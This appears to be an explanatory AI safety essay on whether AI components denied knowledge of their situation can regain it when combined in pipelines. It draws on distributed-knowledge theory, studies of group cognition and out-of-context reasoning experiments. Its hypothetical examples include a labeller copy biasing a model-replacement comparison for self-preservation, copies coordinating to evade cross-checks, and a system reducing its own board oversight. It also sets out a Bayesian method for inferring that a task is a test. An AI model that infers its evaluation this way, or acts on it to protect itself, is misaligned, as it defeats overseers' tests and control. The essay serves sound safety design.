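# How AI components denied knowledge of their situation can regain it when combined

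## What is situational knowledge, and why keep it from an AI component?

Situational knowledge is what an AI system knows about itself, its overseers and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested and what its output is for. AI safety researchers consider this knowledge a possible hazard because a system with harmful aims could use it to behave well during a test and badly afterwards. One proposal for reducing the hazard is to divide a large task among several AI models and tell each only what its share requires, so that it can do useful work without learning what it is, who oversees it or what the whole task is for. But the models have to pass results to one another, and it is unclear whether they remain ignorant when they do. Judging this requires being precise about what the designer is trying to withhold.

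### What there is to know

Some of the facts are about the system itself: that it is an AI model, which company trained it, which version it is, and how its training worked. Others are about its overseers: who reads its output, whether a monitoring program checks it, and what the overseers would do if they found a fault. The rest are about its deployment: whether the current task is a test or real work, which other systems receive the result, and what decision depends on it.

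Most of the literature uses the term "situational awareness" for something close to situational knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a model's ability to access and use information about itself or its deployment context, a definition that concerns only observable outputs and assumes nothing about consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) describes it as a skill, which models can have to different degrees, of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to themselves and their context and applying it when choosing actions. A survey, *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), divides it into knowing facts about oneself, making inferences about one's situation, and acting on both. Situational knowledge is narrower because it leaves out the acting. A designer who wants to keep a fact from a model cares first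 whether the model has it. Whether the model would act on it is a separate question that is harder to test.

The strictest definition comes from *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023). It counts a model as situationally aware if the model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognize which of those stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. Philosophers call this last kind of knowledge "self-locating", and the paper explains it with a story. Brad Pitt wakes up with severe amnesia and reads a newspaper article about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is that man. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, he will not go looking for it. Similarly, a language model may hold a great deal of information about how laboratories test models and fail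 to connect any of it with the task in front of it.

### Strategic awareness is something else

Strategic awareness is a term from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A system that makes and carries out plans has strategic awareness if the world models it plans with can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would result from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the board. A text predictor with a detailed model of the world would also lack it unless it used that model to make plans.

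The two properties overlap, but a system can have one without the other. A chatbot that correctly names the company that trained it has some situational knowledge, but it may not plan at all. A capable planner could understand that computing power is useful to whoever holds it and that a switched-off system achieves nothing, without knowing who is running it today or whether its present task is a test. A plan against particular overseers would draw on both the general understanding and the particular facts needed to apply it.

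The term "strategic awareness" has more than one meaning. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels, from recognizing oneself as a language model to predicting one's own behaviour. At the fourth level, which it calls "strategic awareness", a system reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future existence, modification or deployment. Carlsmith's use of the term instead concerns power in the world at large, and it requires planning.

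### Components, pipelines and an example

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which hold whatever the model learned and normally stay fixed afterwards. The only other information the model has is its context, which is all the text or data it receives while doing a job. Context includes the model's instructions (the prompt), documents, earlier messages and tool results. A tool result is the text that comes back when the model runs a program, queries a database or opens a file, and the model's next step can depend on it.

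A component is one model, or one separately prompted copy of a model, that does a single job in a larger system. Two components can therefore have identical weights and differ only in what they receive. A pipeline is several components joined so that the output of some becomes the input of others. The orchestrator is the component or program that splits the work, instructs the other components and collects their results. Most pipelines also keep a log of what each component received, did and returned. Engineers use logs to find faults, and a component may receive parts of a log as context.

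Suppose a laboratory wants to compare its current model with a successor, and splits the work among four components. The first gives both models the same problems and saves the transcripts. The second marks each answer as correct, wrong or evasive. The third computes the statistics, and the fourth writes the report. An ordinary program is the orchestrator. All four components are copies of the current model, since that is the best model the laboratory has in service. The laboratory does not want any of the copies to know that it will use the result to decide whether to replace the current model.

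The reason for secrecy is clearest in the labelling job. The labeller handles thousands of transcripts, many of them borderline, and a slight bias towards the current model would shift the total while being hard to notice in any single label. Even if nobody at the laboratory believes that the model would prefer to stay in service, they may not want the comparison to depend on assuming that it has no such preference.

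The withheld fact is the fact the designer means to keep from a component, and here it has parts from all three groups. The labeller would have to learn that a comparison is under way and that a replacement depends on it, which are facts about deployment and the overseers' intentions. It would also have to learn that it is a copy of one of the two models. A labeller that knew everything except this last part would be in the same position as the amnesiac with the newspaper.

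Designers have two closely related ways of keeping such a fact back. Scoping means defining a component's task and context so narrowly that situational facts are neither present nor necessary. The labeller, for example, receives only an anonymous transcript and a marking scheme. Compartmentalization means dividing information among the components so that none holds the whole. Leakage occurs when a withheld fact, or evidence for it, reaches a component that was not meant to have it. Evidence counts because a component can do harm without being certain. If the labeller risks nothing by leaning one way on a borderline transcript, a suspicion would be enough for it to act on.

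### The argument for scoping

The case for building systems this way has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Harmful planning against overseers needs situational facts. The planner has to know that it has overseers, what they can see, and what its output will affect.
2. Many valuable tasks do not need those facts.
3. So components that lack those facts can do useful work, and they will be in no position to plan against their overseers.

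Berglund and colleagues give the clearest support for the claim that harmful planning needs situational facts. They describe two ways a model with bad aims could deliberately defeat a safety test, both of which require it to recognise that it is being tested. It could exploit flaws in the test that it learned about in training, for instance by giving false answers that human graders prefer to the true ones. Or it could behave as the developers hoped until the test ended and then change its behaviour.

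The words "on purpose" matter because the premise covers only planning against overseers. A component can cause other harms without knowing its situation, for example by following a malicious user's instructions or by being bad at its job. In the example, if training had left the current model with a habit of preferring answers written in its own style, the labeller would favour the current model without knowing that there was anything to gain, and scoping would not help.

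To support the claim that many tasks don't require such facts, Carlsmith gives the examples of translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting human responses. He thinks none of these seems to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at 2021 levels of performance. He also warns against assuming that an AI system must have an ability because humans use it for the same task. In his view, such predictions have a quite poor record. For example, one might once have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of the time largely lacked it.

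But Carlsmith himself leans the other way. He regards strategic awareness as close to a basic capacity to understand one's surroundings, deal with other agents and see the available routes to a goal, and he expects people to want it in systems that pursue business, military or political objectives. Its usefulness is his main reason for expecting developers to build strategically aware planners. So the premise holds for some jobs but not others, as the four jobs in the example show. Computing a margin of error requires no knowledge of the laboratory, but a writer who does not know what the report's readers have to decide can hardly judge what to put first.

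The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the component has no other way to know the fact. Even if the task does not require the fact and nobody has supplied it, the component may have learned it in training or may infer it.

### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives the fullest background to the argument. Earlier writing on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had mostly pictured a single agent with its own goals. Drexler starts from how developers make AI systems and what customers use them for. He argues that people want services, which are bounded tasks that a system completes with limited time and resources. One of those services can be developing more services. In time, the collection could do everything a general agent could do without containing such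 an agent. He means this partly as a description of where the field was heading and partly as advice.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system receives a text, returns a text and then stops. It might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry, and Drexler sees no danger in that. If developers optimize the system for quality and efficiency, it will use all this knowledge for translating, since computing anything else would make it less efficient. Engineering design is his harder case, because a useful design system has to talk with people, model the physical world and produce plans, the combination that worried earlier writers. He divides this system into parts. One turns conversation into informal concepts, another turns those concepts into technical specifications, and a core process generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. No part has the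 task of improving itself or of steering the world towards some preferred state.

In both examples, the safety comes from the focus of the task, and ignorance plays little part. Drexler says explicitly that one can bound a system's task without bounding its knowledge of the world. His support for scoping is in other chapters, where he argues that a system which never receives a piece of information, either in training or while it is working, can neither hold that information nor pass it on. A system can work out some missing facts for itself, but not all of them; for example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. The same principle applies to joined systems, because a component cannot transfer information it does not have, however the components encode their messages. In a chapter on preventing collusion among components, Drexler recommends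 what amounts to scoping, with each component given the information relevant to its task but typically not information about its general circumstances.

The principle is hard to dispute, but it only limits each component to the information that component has received, directly or through others. The pipeline as a whole can still hold more information than its least informed component, and two components can each hold half of the relevant information. Drexler grants that some configurations of harmless components could behave in unexpected and problematic ways. He expects developers to notice and avoid these, which he considers easier than confining a single agent that rewrites itself.

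Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agrees with Drexler that services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds one superhuman general system, but he doubts the rest of Drexler's argument. Making each service weaker makes it easier to keep safe by itself, but harder to combine with others into something that competes with a unified agent. Many tasks also do not split cleanly. While writing his essay, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time, and he could not see how to divide that among services. These objections concern competitiveness, so a designer willing to use a slower or clumsier system can accept them. Ngo also worries that a service assigning work to all the others would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow plans over long periods, which is a harder problem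 for scoping. The laboratory in the example can avoid this by using an ordinary program as its orchestrator, because people have already worked out the four jobs. A model that split up the work itself would need to know what the comparison was about.

### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith, who takes the danger from planning systems seriously, gives scoping some support. He lists specialization among the reasons an automated economy might do without strategically aware planners, since highly specialized systems may need less planning and strategic awareness. But he leaves open how much of both these systems might show when combined, and elsewhere he sketches an automated chief executive made up of systems that individually neither plan nor have strategic awareness.

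When he returns to specialization as a safety measure, he now means systems that have narrow skills but are still, by hypothesis, planners with strategic awareness. His example is a system that is good at one kind of scientific research and poor at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy. It could be about as useful against cancer as a general system and much less dangerous, because of the skills it lacks. It may still understand its situation perfectly well. The passage is therefore weak evidence for keeping components uninformed, though someone looking for an endorsement of "specialized AI" could easily take it for one.

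Carlsmith also describes the drawbacks of specialization. General systems adapt better when the work changes, and they can be cheaper to make and store, which is why people carry one phone instead of a separate torch, camera and microphone. Specialized systems are harder to coordinate, and if they are coordinated well, together they can act as "a quite general and agentic system". He adds that a sophisticated system might use one piece of information to infer another, strategically important one, even where no human could have foreseen the inference. Modules that interact in complicated ways could also give rise to goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed.

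### Narrow by training, narrow by prompt

Both authors wrote before it was common to build a system from many copies of one general model, and "specialized" has since come to mean two different things. AlphaGo is narrow by training. Its designers trained it on Go, so its weights contain nothing about laboratories or overseers that any context could bring out. A component that is narrow by prompt is a general model instructed to do one job. The instructions restrict what the model is likely to do but don't remove any knowledge from its weights.

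Most current systems are the prompted kind, as is every copy in the laboratory's comparison. Drexler's principle applies to them only in part, because it requires that the information be absent in both training and use, and a prompt controls only use. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that training AI systems on large bodies of internet text, the usual way of giving them information about the world, seems ill-suited to limiting their understanding of their strategic situation. According to Berglund and colleagues, models get this knowledge from papers, textbooks and code about language models in the training text, and from later training, in which human raters score the answers and which rewards the model for accurate statements about itself.

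They also showed that facts from training can shape an answer when the prompt never mentions them. They trained versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 further on descriptions of invented chatbots, including which company made each one and that one of them, Pangolin, answers in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked the models how the chatbot would reply to an ordinary question in English. The models failed when training simply repeated the descriptions. When training included about 300 paraphrases of each description, the models succeeded if the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded if it named only the company, which required joining two facts. Larger models did better. These models are now old, and the experiment tested whether they could recall and use facts about fictitious products, not whether they knew their own situation. But it does show that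 a component can use a fact from its training even when the prompt leaves it out.

Researchers disagree about how much current models know about their own situation. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties and rated situational awareness "weakly implausible". The methodologically strongest study found against it, and the two positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorized text. Stricter scoring would lower the rating to "highly implausible", while more generous scoring could raise it to "weakly plausible". The evidence also stops at systems from mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues place a generation behind the frontier. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading models as starting to reliably show instances of situational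 awareness, both in outside evaluators' experiments and in developers' own tests before release. It adds that research into whether this can be prevented is at an early stage.

Part of the disagreement is about standards. Uuk and colleagues grade how well a study proves its point, but a model can do something that no study has yet proved to their satisfaction. Their central doubt also matters less to a designer who wants to withhold facts. If a component produces its maker's name from memory, without self-knowledge, the name still appears in its output, where a later step or another component can use it.

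In the laboratory's comparison, the weights of all four copies probably already contain the general part of the withheld fact, which is that laboratories compare models and replace old ones with new ones. No prompt can remove that knowledge. The weights cannot contain the specific facts that this comparison is taking place and that the current model's fate depends on it, because the laboratory planned the comparison after training ended. A copy can learn these specific facts only from its context or by inference from it, so scoping can withhold at most these.

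## Can a system know what none of its components knows?

Scoping limits what each component receives, but the components together might still have, or act on, a fact that the designer has kept from every one of them. People often say that a company or crew knows something none of its members knows, and Carlsmith makes a similar claim about AI.

### The automated chief executive

Carlsmith imagines a system that does the long-term planning that a company's chief executive would do. One component predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. A second generates plans that the first predicts will bring high earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into sub-tasks and assigns them to further systems. Together the four components pursue higher earnings by means the judges would accept, although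 none of them does so alone. Carlsmith counts the combination as a planner with strategic awareness. His definition of planning allows this because it does not require a planner's parts to be planners.

He stresses that the engineers in this case deliberately built a planner out of modules. He separately suggests that interacting modules could produce goal-directed behaviour nobody designed, but he gives no example.

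No component has the company's goal, but the earnings predictor can do its job only if it models what would happen if the company bought a supplier or lost a regulator's goodwill. Such a model is most of what strategic awareness requires. The rest is using the model to plan, which the other components do. So the example shows how a system can have a goal that none of its parts has, but not how it could have knowledge that none of its parts has.

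The example is still a problem for the argument for scoping. Suppose the second component proposes that the board review the system's decisions once a year instead of every month. The predictor scores the plan highly because reviews delay deals. The third component predicts that the judges would approve, and the fourth sends out the instructions. The system has now weakened its own oversight, whether or not this counts as planning against its overseers. The predictor had to know that board reviews cause delays, but no component had to know that the board was reviewing the system it belonged to. A single planner would need this self-locating knowledge to act against its overseers. Here the connections between components take its place, because the fourth component carries out the best-scoring plan in the same company that oversees the system.

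### Distributed, individual and common knowledge

"The system knows" can mean several things. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguished these meanings for networks of processors that have their own memories and exchange messages. They first define what a single processor knows. Its view is the information it has at a given moment, which can depend only on what it started with and what it has observed since. It knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that would give it the same view, because it cannot tell those situations apart.

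For a group, they define four conditions:

- **Distributed knowledge (D):** someone who knew everything that each member knows would know the fact. If one member knows A, and another knows that A implies B, the group has distributed knowledge of B.
- **Someone knows (S):** at least one member knows the fact.
- **Everyone knows (E):** each member knows the fact.
- **Common knowledge (C):** everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

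Each condition implies the weaker ones, so C → E → S → D. All four imply that the fact is true, because on this definition nobody can know something false.

Two parts of the withheld fact in the laboratory's comparison are that one of the two models is now in service and that the laboratory will retire the loser. Each part could be true or false, so there are four possible situations. Suppose the first component, which sends the problems to both models, sees their names and recognizes one as the model in service. It can then rule out two situations, but it doesn't know whether the laboratory will retire either model. The report writer sees only "Model A" and "Model B", but its template has a heading about which model to retire. It can also rule out two situations, but it doesn't know whether either model is in service. Only one situation fits what both components know. Together they have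 distributed knowledge that the model in service will be retired if it loses, although neither component knows this. The labeller, which sees an anonymous transcript, cannot rule out any of the four situations.

If a log entry with the model names reaches the report writer, the writer knows the combined fact. Halpern and Moses call this step "fact discovery". Their example is detecting deadlock, in which each of several processors is waiting for another and none can continue. The processors have distributed knowledge of the deadlock, and a detection program brings that knowledge to at least one of them. Network engineers want this to happen, but a designer who relies on scoping wants to prevent it.

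If the same evidence reaches all four components, they can all know the fact, but it is not common knowledge unless each component also knows what the others received, what they know about one another, and so on. Halpern and Moses point out that all the conditions coincide when processors share one memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents, so whatever follows from the memory is common knowledge. A pipeline in which every component reads the whole of a shared log comes close to this, so compartmentalization keeps little information from any component.

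Copies of one model can also have common knowledge before they exchange any messages. Halpern and Moses describe community membership as one source of common knowledge. Licensed drivers, for example, have common knowledge of what a red light means. In a network, the equivalent is information that engineers put into every processor before it joins. If the four components have common knowledge that they are copies, whatever they all learned in training about how laboratories replace models can be common knowledge too.

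Under these definitions, a processor knows everything that follows from its view, however difficult the deduction. Halpern and Moses mention a narrower alternative, in which a processor knows only what appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. The broader definition suits a designer who cannot be sure which deductions a capable model will miss. But it also requires certainty, so a labeller's strong suspicion that its own model's future is at stake does not count as knowledge. A pipeline can therefore leak information about a withheld fact even when its components lack distributed knowledge of it.

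### What each danger requires

A single component can act on a withheld fact only if it has the whole fact, and it matters a great deal which component that is. If the component that computes the margin of error learns what is at stake, a false result would be easy to catch, because a program can repeat the calculation. The labeller's judgments on borderline transcripts can't be checked this way. Knowledge distributed across components gives none of them a reason to act, but a few ordinary messages could be enough to give the whole fact to a component like the labeller.

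To coordinate, copies need more than knowledge of what is at stake. Suppose the laboratory has two copies mark every transcript and investigates all disagreements. If only one copy favours the current model, the laboratory will investigate, so each copy needs the other to favour that model on the same transcripts.

Halpern and Moses illustrate the gap with a puzzle about muddy children. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and answered yes at once. So both answer yes the second time. They could never have worked this out without the announcement,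 and telling each child privately would not have helped. By the same logic, components can sometimes work out more from a message sent openly to all of them than from the same message sent to each one separately.

The coordinated attack problem shows how hard it is to guarantee joint action. Two generals on separate hills will win only if they attack at the same time, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A proposes an attack at dawn but needs to know that General B received the message. B sends an acknowledgement but then needs to know that it arrived, and so on.

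No number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. Suppose some number were, and take the smallest. It cannot be zero, because B would not know about the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack whether or not it arrives. The last message is then unnecessary, so a smaller number would be enough, which contradicts the assumption. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that guaranteed simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and that unreliable communication cannot produce it.

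This is less reassuring for the laboratory than it sounds, because the labellers do not have to act simultaneously and may not require certainty. Halpern and Moses define weaker conditions, which real networks can often meet, for actions that happen eventually or within a fixed time of one another. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) develops another notion of common knowledge for settings where the traditional kind does not arise. A labeller willing to take a risk only needs to think that the other will probably lean the same way, and knowing that the other is a copy of itself gives it some reason to think so.

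Another danger is that a pipeline can favour the current model even if no component knows anything about the stakes. Suppose a program revises the marking scheme after each run and keeps whichever version draws the fewest complaints from engineers. If the engineers who built the current model file many complaints when it scores badly, the scheme will drift in its favour. The labeller applies the scheme honestly, and the program only counts complaints, yet the pipeline behaves as if it were protecting the current model. This is consistent with Drexler's principle that a system cannot use information it never received, because the engineers knew what was at stake and their knowledge entered the pipeline as a count of complaints. A search of the components' prompts for mentions of replacement would therefore find nothing.

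### A ship's position

The best-known argument that groups can know more than their members comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), his study of navigation teams on US Navy ships, treats the team as a single cognitive and computational system. He argues that groups must have cognitive properties that one could not predict from the properties of their members. His study bears on AI components only by analogy, because the teams were made up of people, and they were working out a ship's position rather than facts about their own overseers.

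*Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of the book, describes the procedure. When the ship is in a harbour, a team of up to ten people fixes its position about every three minutes. At a signal, two observers on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks, read the bearings from a scale and report them by intercom. A recorder writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter draws the bearings as three lines on a chart, and the ship lies in the small triangle where they cross. No one person is aware of everything happening at any moment.

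The observers' job looks much like a scoped component's. According to Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, a bearing may be only three digits on a scale to the observer. The plotter has to recover the direction that the digits stand for and combine three such directions into a position, so somebody does know where the ship is. Faulkner (2022), in *Collective and extended knowledge*, says that at the end of the cycle the head of navigation, the captain and other members of the team know the location, although it took a team to produce that knowledge. In Halpern and Moses's terms, the plotter turns distributed knowledge into individual knowledge. The ship is therefore a poor example of a system acting on a fact that no part represents, and a better example of people contributing to a result without having to think about what their contribution means.

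The observers know what their numbers are for, but according to Seifert and Hutchins they have little reason to think about it. Two lines would be enough to fix a position, but a third lets the plotter detect the observers' mistakes, because a wrong bearing makes the triangle formed by the lines larger. Team members start with the simplest jobs and work their way up, so the plotter has usually been an observer and can often tell how a mistake arose. In a pipeline made of copies, every component could in principle do every other component's job from the start.

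Bruno Latour, another contributor to the Keller and Bazerman symposium, goes further than Hutchins. He thinks it is meaningless to ask what is in the plotter's mind, and would only observe how the plotter coordinates bearings, instructions and chart. That may be a reasonable approach for anthropology, but a designer cannot adopt it, because whether the labeller can deliberately favour the current model depends on what the labeller has learned. A designer who describes the whole pipeline but leaves this out will miss the danger.

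### Voting and group agents

Kallestrup argues in *Who Knows?* that groups with an organizational structure can know things that their members may not. In simple cases, a group could at least hold a view that no member holds. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* gives the example of averaging stockbrokers' estimates of a company's future share price, where the average may be a figure that no stockbroker proposed.

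In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use voting to build a stronger case. Suppose a group of three must decide on a conclusion that holds if and only if three premises are all true. Each member rejects a different premise and accepts the other two, so every member rejects the conclusion. But each premise has two votes out of three, so if the group votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results, it accepts a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit argue that a group which wants its positions to be consistent over time cannot always follow the majority on each question separately, and that such a group can be an agent with attitudes of its own.

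An orchestrator could run the same procedure. It might ask three components whether the pipeline is comparing two models, whether one of those models is in service, and whether the laboratory will retire the loser. Each component doubts a different premise. The orchestrator takes the majority answer to each question and concludes that the future of the model in service is at stake. If all three premises are true, and the components that accept each premise know it to be true, the components have distributed knowledge of this conclusion even though each rejects it.

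But the orchestrator, an ordinary program, has to store its conclusion before the system can use it, so the fact is in its memory even though none of the three voters has it. The orchestrator has no goals regarding the outcome, but any component that later receives the stored value has the withheld fact. The example supports List and Pettit's claim that a group's position can differ from its members' positions, but not the stronger claim that a system can use a fact that exists nowhere inside it.

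### Is it only the designer's plan?

One reply to all these cases is that the parts merely carry out somebody else's plan. Engineers chose the chief executive's objective and connected its components. Naval regulations, standard training and the ship's own practices determine what each member of the navigation team does. Somebody wrote the voting rule. On this view, any intelligence that seems to belong to the group belongs to its designers.

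The reply is largely right about where the organization came from, and that is somewhat reassuring, because a designer can examine a plan before using it. But a plan doesn't specify every result of the procedure it describes. The engineers who built the automated chief executive may never have imagined the proposal to reduce board reviews, but the system would still adopt it if it scored well.

The organization does not always come from a designer. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a large ship that lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering a harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new, stable way of working that, in retrospect, one would hope a designer could produce. Some of it came from conscious reflection, but the new division of mental work arose without such reflection, as each person adapted to what seemed to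 be the demands of their own task. Hutchins concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

This is evidence against the reply, though it comes from one incident among trained people who shared a goal. It also concerns organization rather than knowledge, since nobody had grasped the team's new pattern of work and the team could follow that pattern without representing it. The case therefore lends some support to Carlsmith's suggestion that interacting parts can produce organized behaviour nobody planned. In the laboratory's pipeline, an ordinary program fixes what each component does, so the components have little room to reorganize. If they could pass work to one another, or if a model were the orchestrator, they might settle into an arrangement nobody had specified, and a withheld fact could then pass between them by a route the designer had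 not planned.

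## What can a component work out from its own task?

Carlsmith warns that a system may infer strategically important facts from information that looked harmless, and this applies even to a component that works alone. If the labeller in the laboratory's comparison never receives a message from the other three components or sees a log, it still has the transcripts, the marking scheme and whatever it learned in training. Those may be enough for it to guess what its work is for.

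### The inference problem

Designers of secure databases have dealt with a similar difficulty for decades. They call it the inference problem, in which a user can combine answers that the rules permit to work out one that the rules forbid.

Suppose a company's personnel database gives total pay for groups but does not reveal any one person's salary. A user asks for the total pay of a department of twelve, and then for the total for everyone in it who joined before this year. If only one person joined this year, the difference between the two totals is that person's salary. A rule against totals for small groups would not prevent this, because these groups have twelve and eleven members.

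The administrator could have the database record the first query and refuse the second, but this catches only inferences drawn from the database's own answers. In a department of two, either employee can subtract her own salary from the total to learn her colleague's. No record of queries will show this, because she didn't get her own salary from the database. Refusals can also reveal information. If the database answers "no" for employees who aren't under investigation and refuses to answer for those who are, a refusal reveals that the employee is under investigation.

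A component is in much the same position as the employee in the department of two, because it adds knowledge from training to whatever the designer gives it. The designer is worse off than the administrator, who at least knows which column is secret and which queries use it. To be sure the labeller doesn't know the withheld fact, the designer would have to foresee every way an ordinary feature of a transcript could be evidence about it. A component that knows more than the designer about how language models write, or how laboratories test them, may notice connections the designer missed.

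### Adding up clues

The database user subtracts one number from another and is certain of the result, but the labeller will usually have only clues, so its inference will be only probable.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the current model's labelling jobs is a comparison with its own successor. Before looking at the transcripts, the model should give a probability of 0.1%, its prior, to the hypothesis that this job is one of them. The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the clue is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Under Bayes's rule, the model multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by that ratio, so a clue with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

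The labeller now notices that half the transcripts share its habits of phrasing, that every problem appears twice with answers in two different styles, and that the marking scheme separates evasive answers from wrong ones. This example uses invented likelihood ratios of 20, 10 and 8 for these clues. It also assumes that, if one already knew whether the hypothesis was true, seeing one clue wouldn't change the probability of the others.

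| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| Its own phrasing | 20 | 20 : 999 | 2% |
| Each problem twice | 10 | 200 : 999 | 17% |
| Evasive answers marked separately | 8 | 1,600 : 999 | 62% |

The strongest clue by itself raises the probability to only 2%. A designer who examined each clue in the task separately would find nothing alarming, even though the three together make the hypothesis more likely than not.

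This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the clues are independent. Suppose that one in ten of the labeller's other jobs compares two models unrelated to it. Suppose also that these jobs repeat problems and mark evasive answers separately just as often as a comparison with the successor does, and that no other kind of job repeats its problems. The labeller can then infer from the repeated problems that it is marking a comparison of some kind. Once it knows that, the separate mark for evasive answers provides no further evidence, so the ratio for that clue falls from 8 to 1 and the probability stays at 17%. If the first clue already implied the other two, the probability would stay at 2%. Dependence can also make the evidence stronger, when two clues mean little separately but only one hypothesis explains their combination.

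The prior matters as much as the clues. If one job in 100 were a comparison with the successor, the same three independent clues would raise the probability to 94%. If it were one in 100,000, they would raise it to less than 2%. A laboratory that regularly uses its current model to judge the next one therefore makes the inference easier, particularly if it publishes the practice and the model learns of it in training.

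Even 17% may be too high for the laboratory's purposes, since the labeller could act on a suspicion. But the calculation is for an ideal reasoner, and a real model might not notice the clues or weigh them correctly.

### Joining clues to facts from training

The labeller in the example used facts that it had learned in training and that were not in its prompt, such as how its own answers usually sound and what a comparison of models looks like. This is called out-of-context reasoning. Most experiments on it use invented facts, so the model cannot answer correctly from something it read before the experiment. These experiments test whether models can make this kind of inference, not whether they know their own situation.

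Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could reconstruct a fact that a developer had removed from its training data, using hints scattered across many documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and an unnamed one with a label such as "City 50337". The unnamed cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one, so no single statement revealed much about which city it was. When asked which city a label stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, though the statements never mentioned food.

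In the other four tasks, the hidden information was more abstract. In one, the models saw single flips of biased coins and had to report the bias. In another, they saw inputs and outputs of an unknown arithmetic function, one pair at a time, and had to write its definition or work backwards from output to input. The third was a harder version that mixed two functions and gave neither a name. In the last, the models saw whether sums of hidden ones and zeros were odd or even, and had to recover the values.

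GPT-3.5 gave the right hidden values in the last task an average probability of 80%, but it failed to learn some of the functions and scored poorly on mixed functions, though still above the baseline. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks where the two models were compared. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage such inferences in cases that matter for safety, which would be much more complex. Both models are now several generations old.

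The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples directly into GPT-3.5's prompt. The model did worse than after training, and it essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden values. But the researchers did not let it write out any reasoning first, which current models routinely do. The result is therefore weak evidence that a component cannot infer much from its context, and weak support for scoping.

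Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found much less ability. They trained several open models, mainly a version of LLaMA 2, on facts about fictional people, such as that one was born in 2000 and that another was born in the same year as the first. After checking that the models had learned these facts, they asked for the second person's birth year. The main model was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among twenty years. Placing the two facts side by side in the training text raised this only to 6%. With both facts in the prompt, the model was right every time.

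The two results are compatible because Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of observations of each hidden fact, while Hu and colleagues asked theirs to join two separate facts about different people. Further tests suggested that the difficulty was in retrieving the facts rather than reasoning about them. This is only slightly reassuring for the laboratory, because the labeller would not have to recall half of what it needs. It can see that its batch contains every problem twice.

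A later experiment is closer to the labeller's position because it puts the general facts in training and the evidence in the prompt. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, without sample conversations. Pangolin, borrowed from Berglund and colleagues, answers in German. Albatross says only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies had one of these habits, and asked the model for its name. The models had to infer the name from the behaviour, the reverse of Berglund and colleagues' test, much as the labeller would have to infer its situation from the look of its task.

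GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any German replies and at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more. Because the starting rate was already high, the evidence was less decisive than the 84% suggests. If these frequencies are treated as degrees of belief, the German replies had a likelihood ratio of about 5.5. GPT-4o could not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing many words that began with vowels. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Both models were better at describing the habit than at naming the chatbot that had it.

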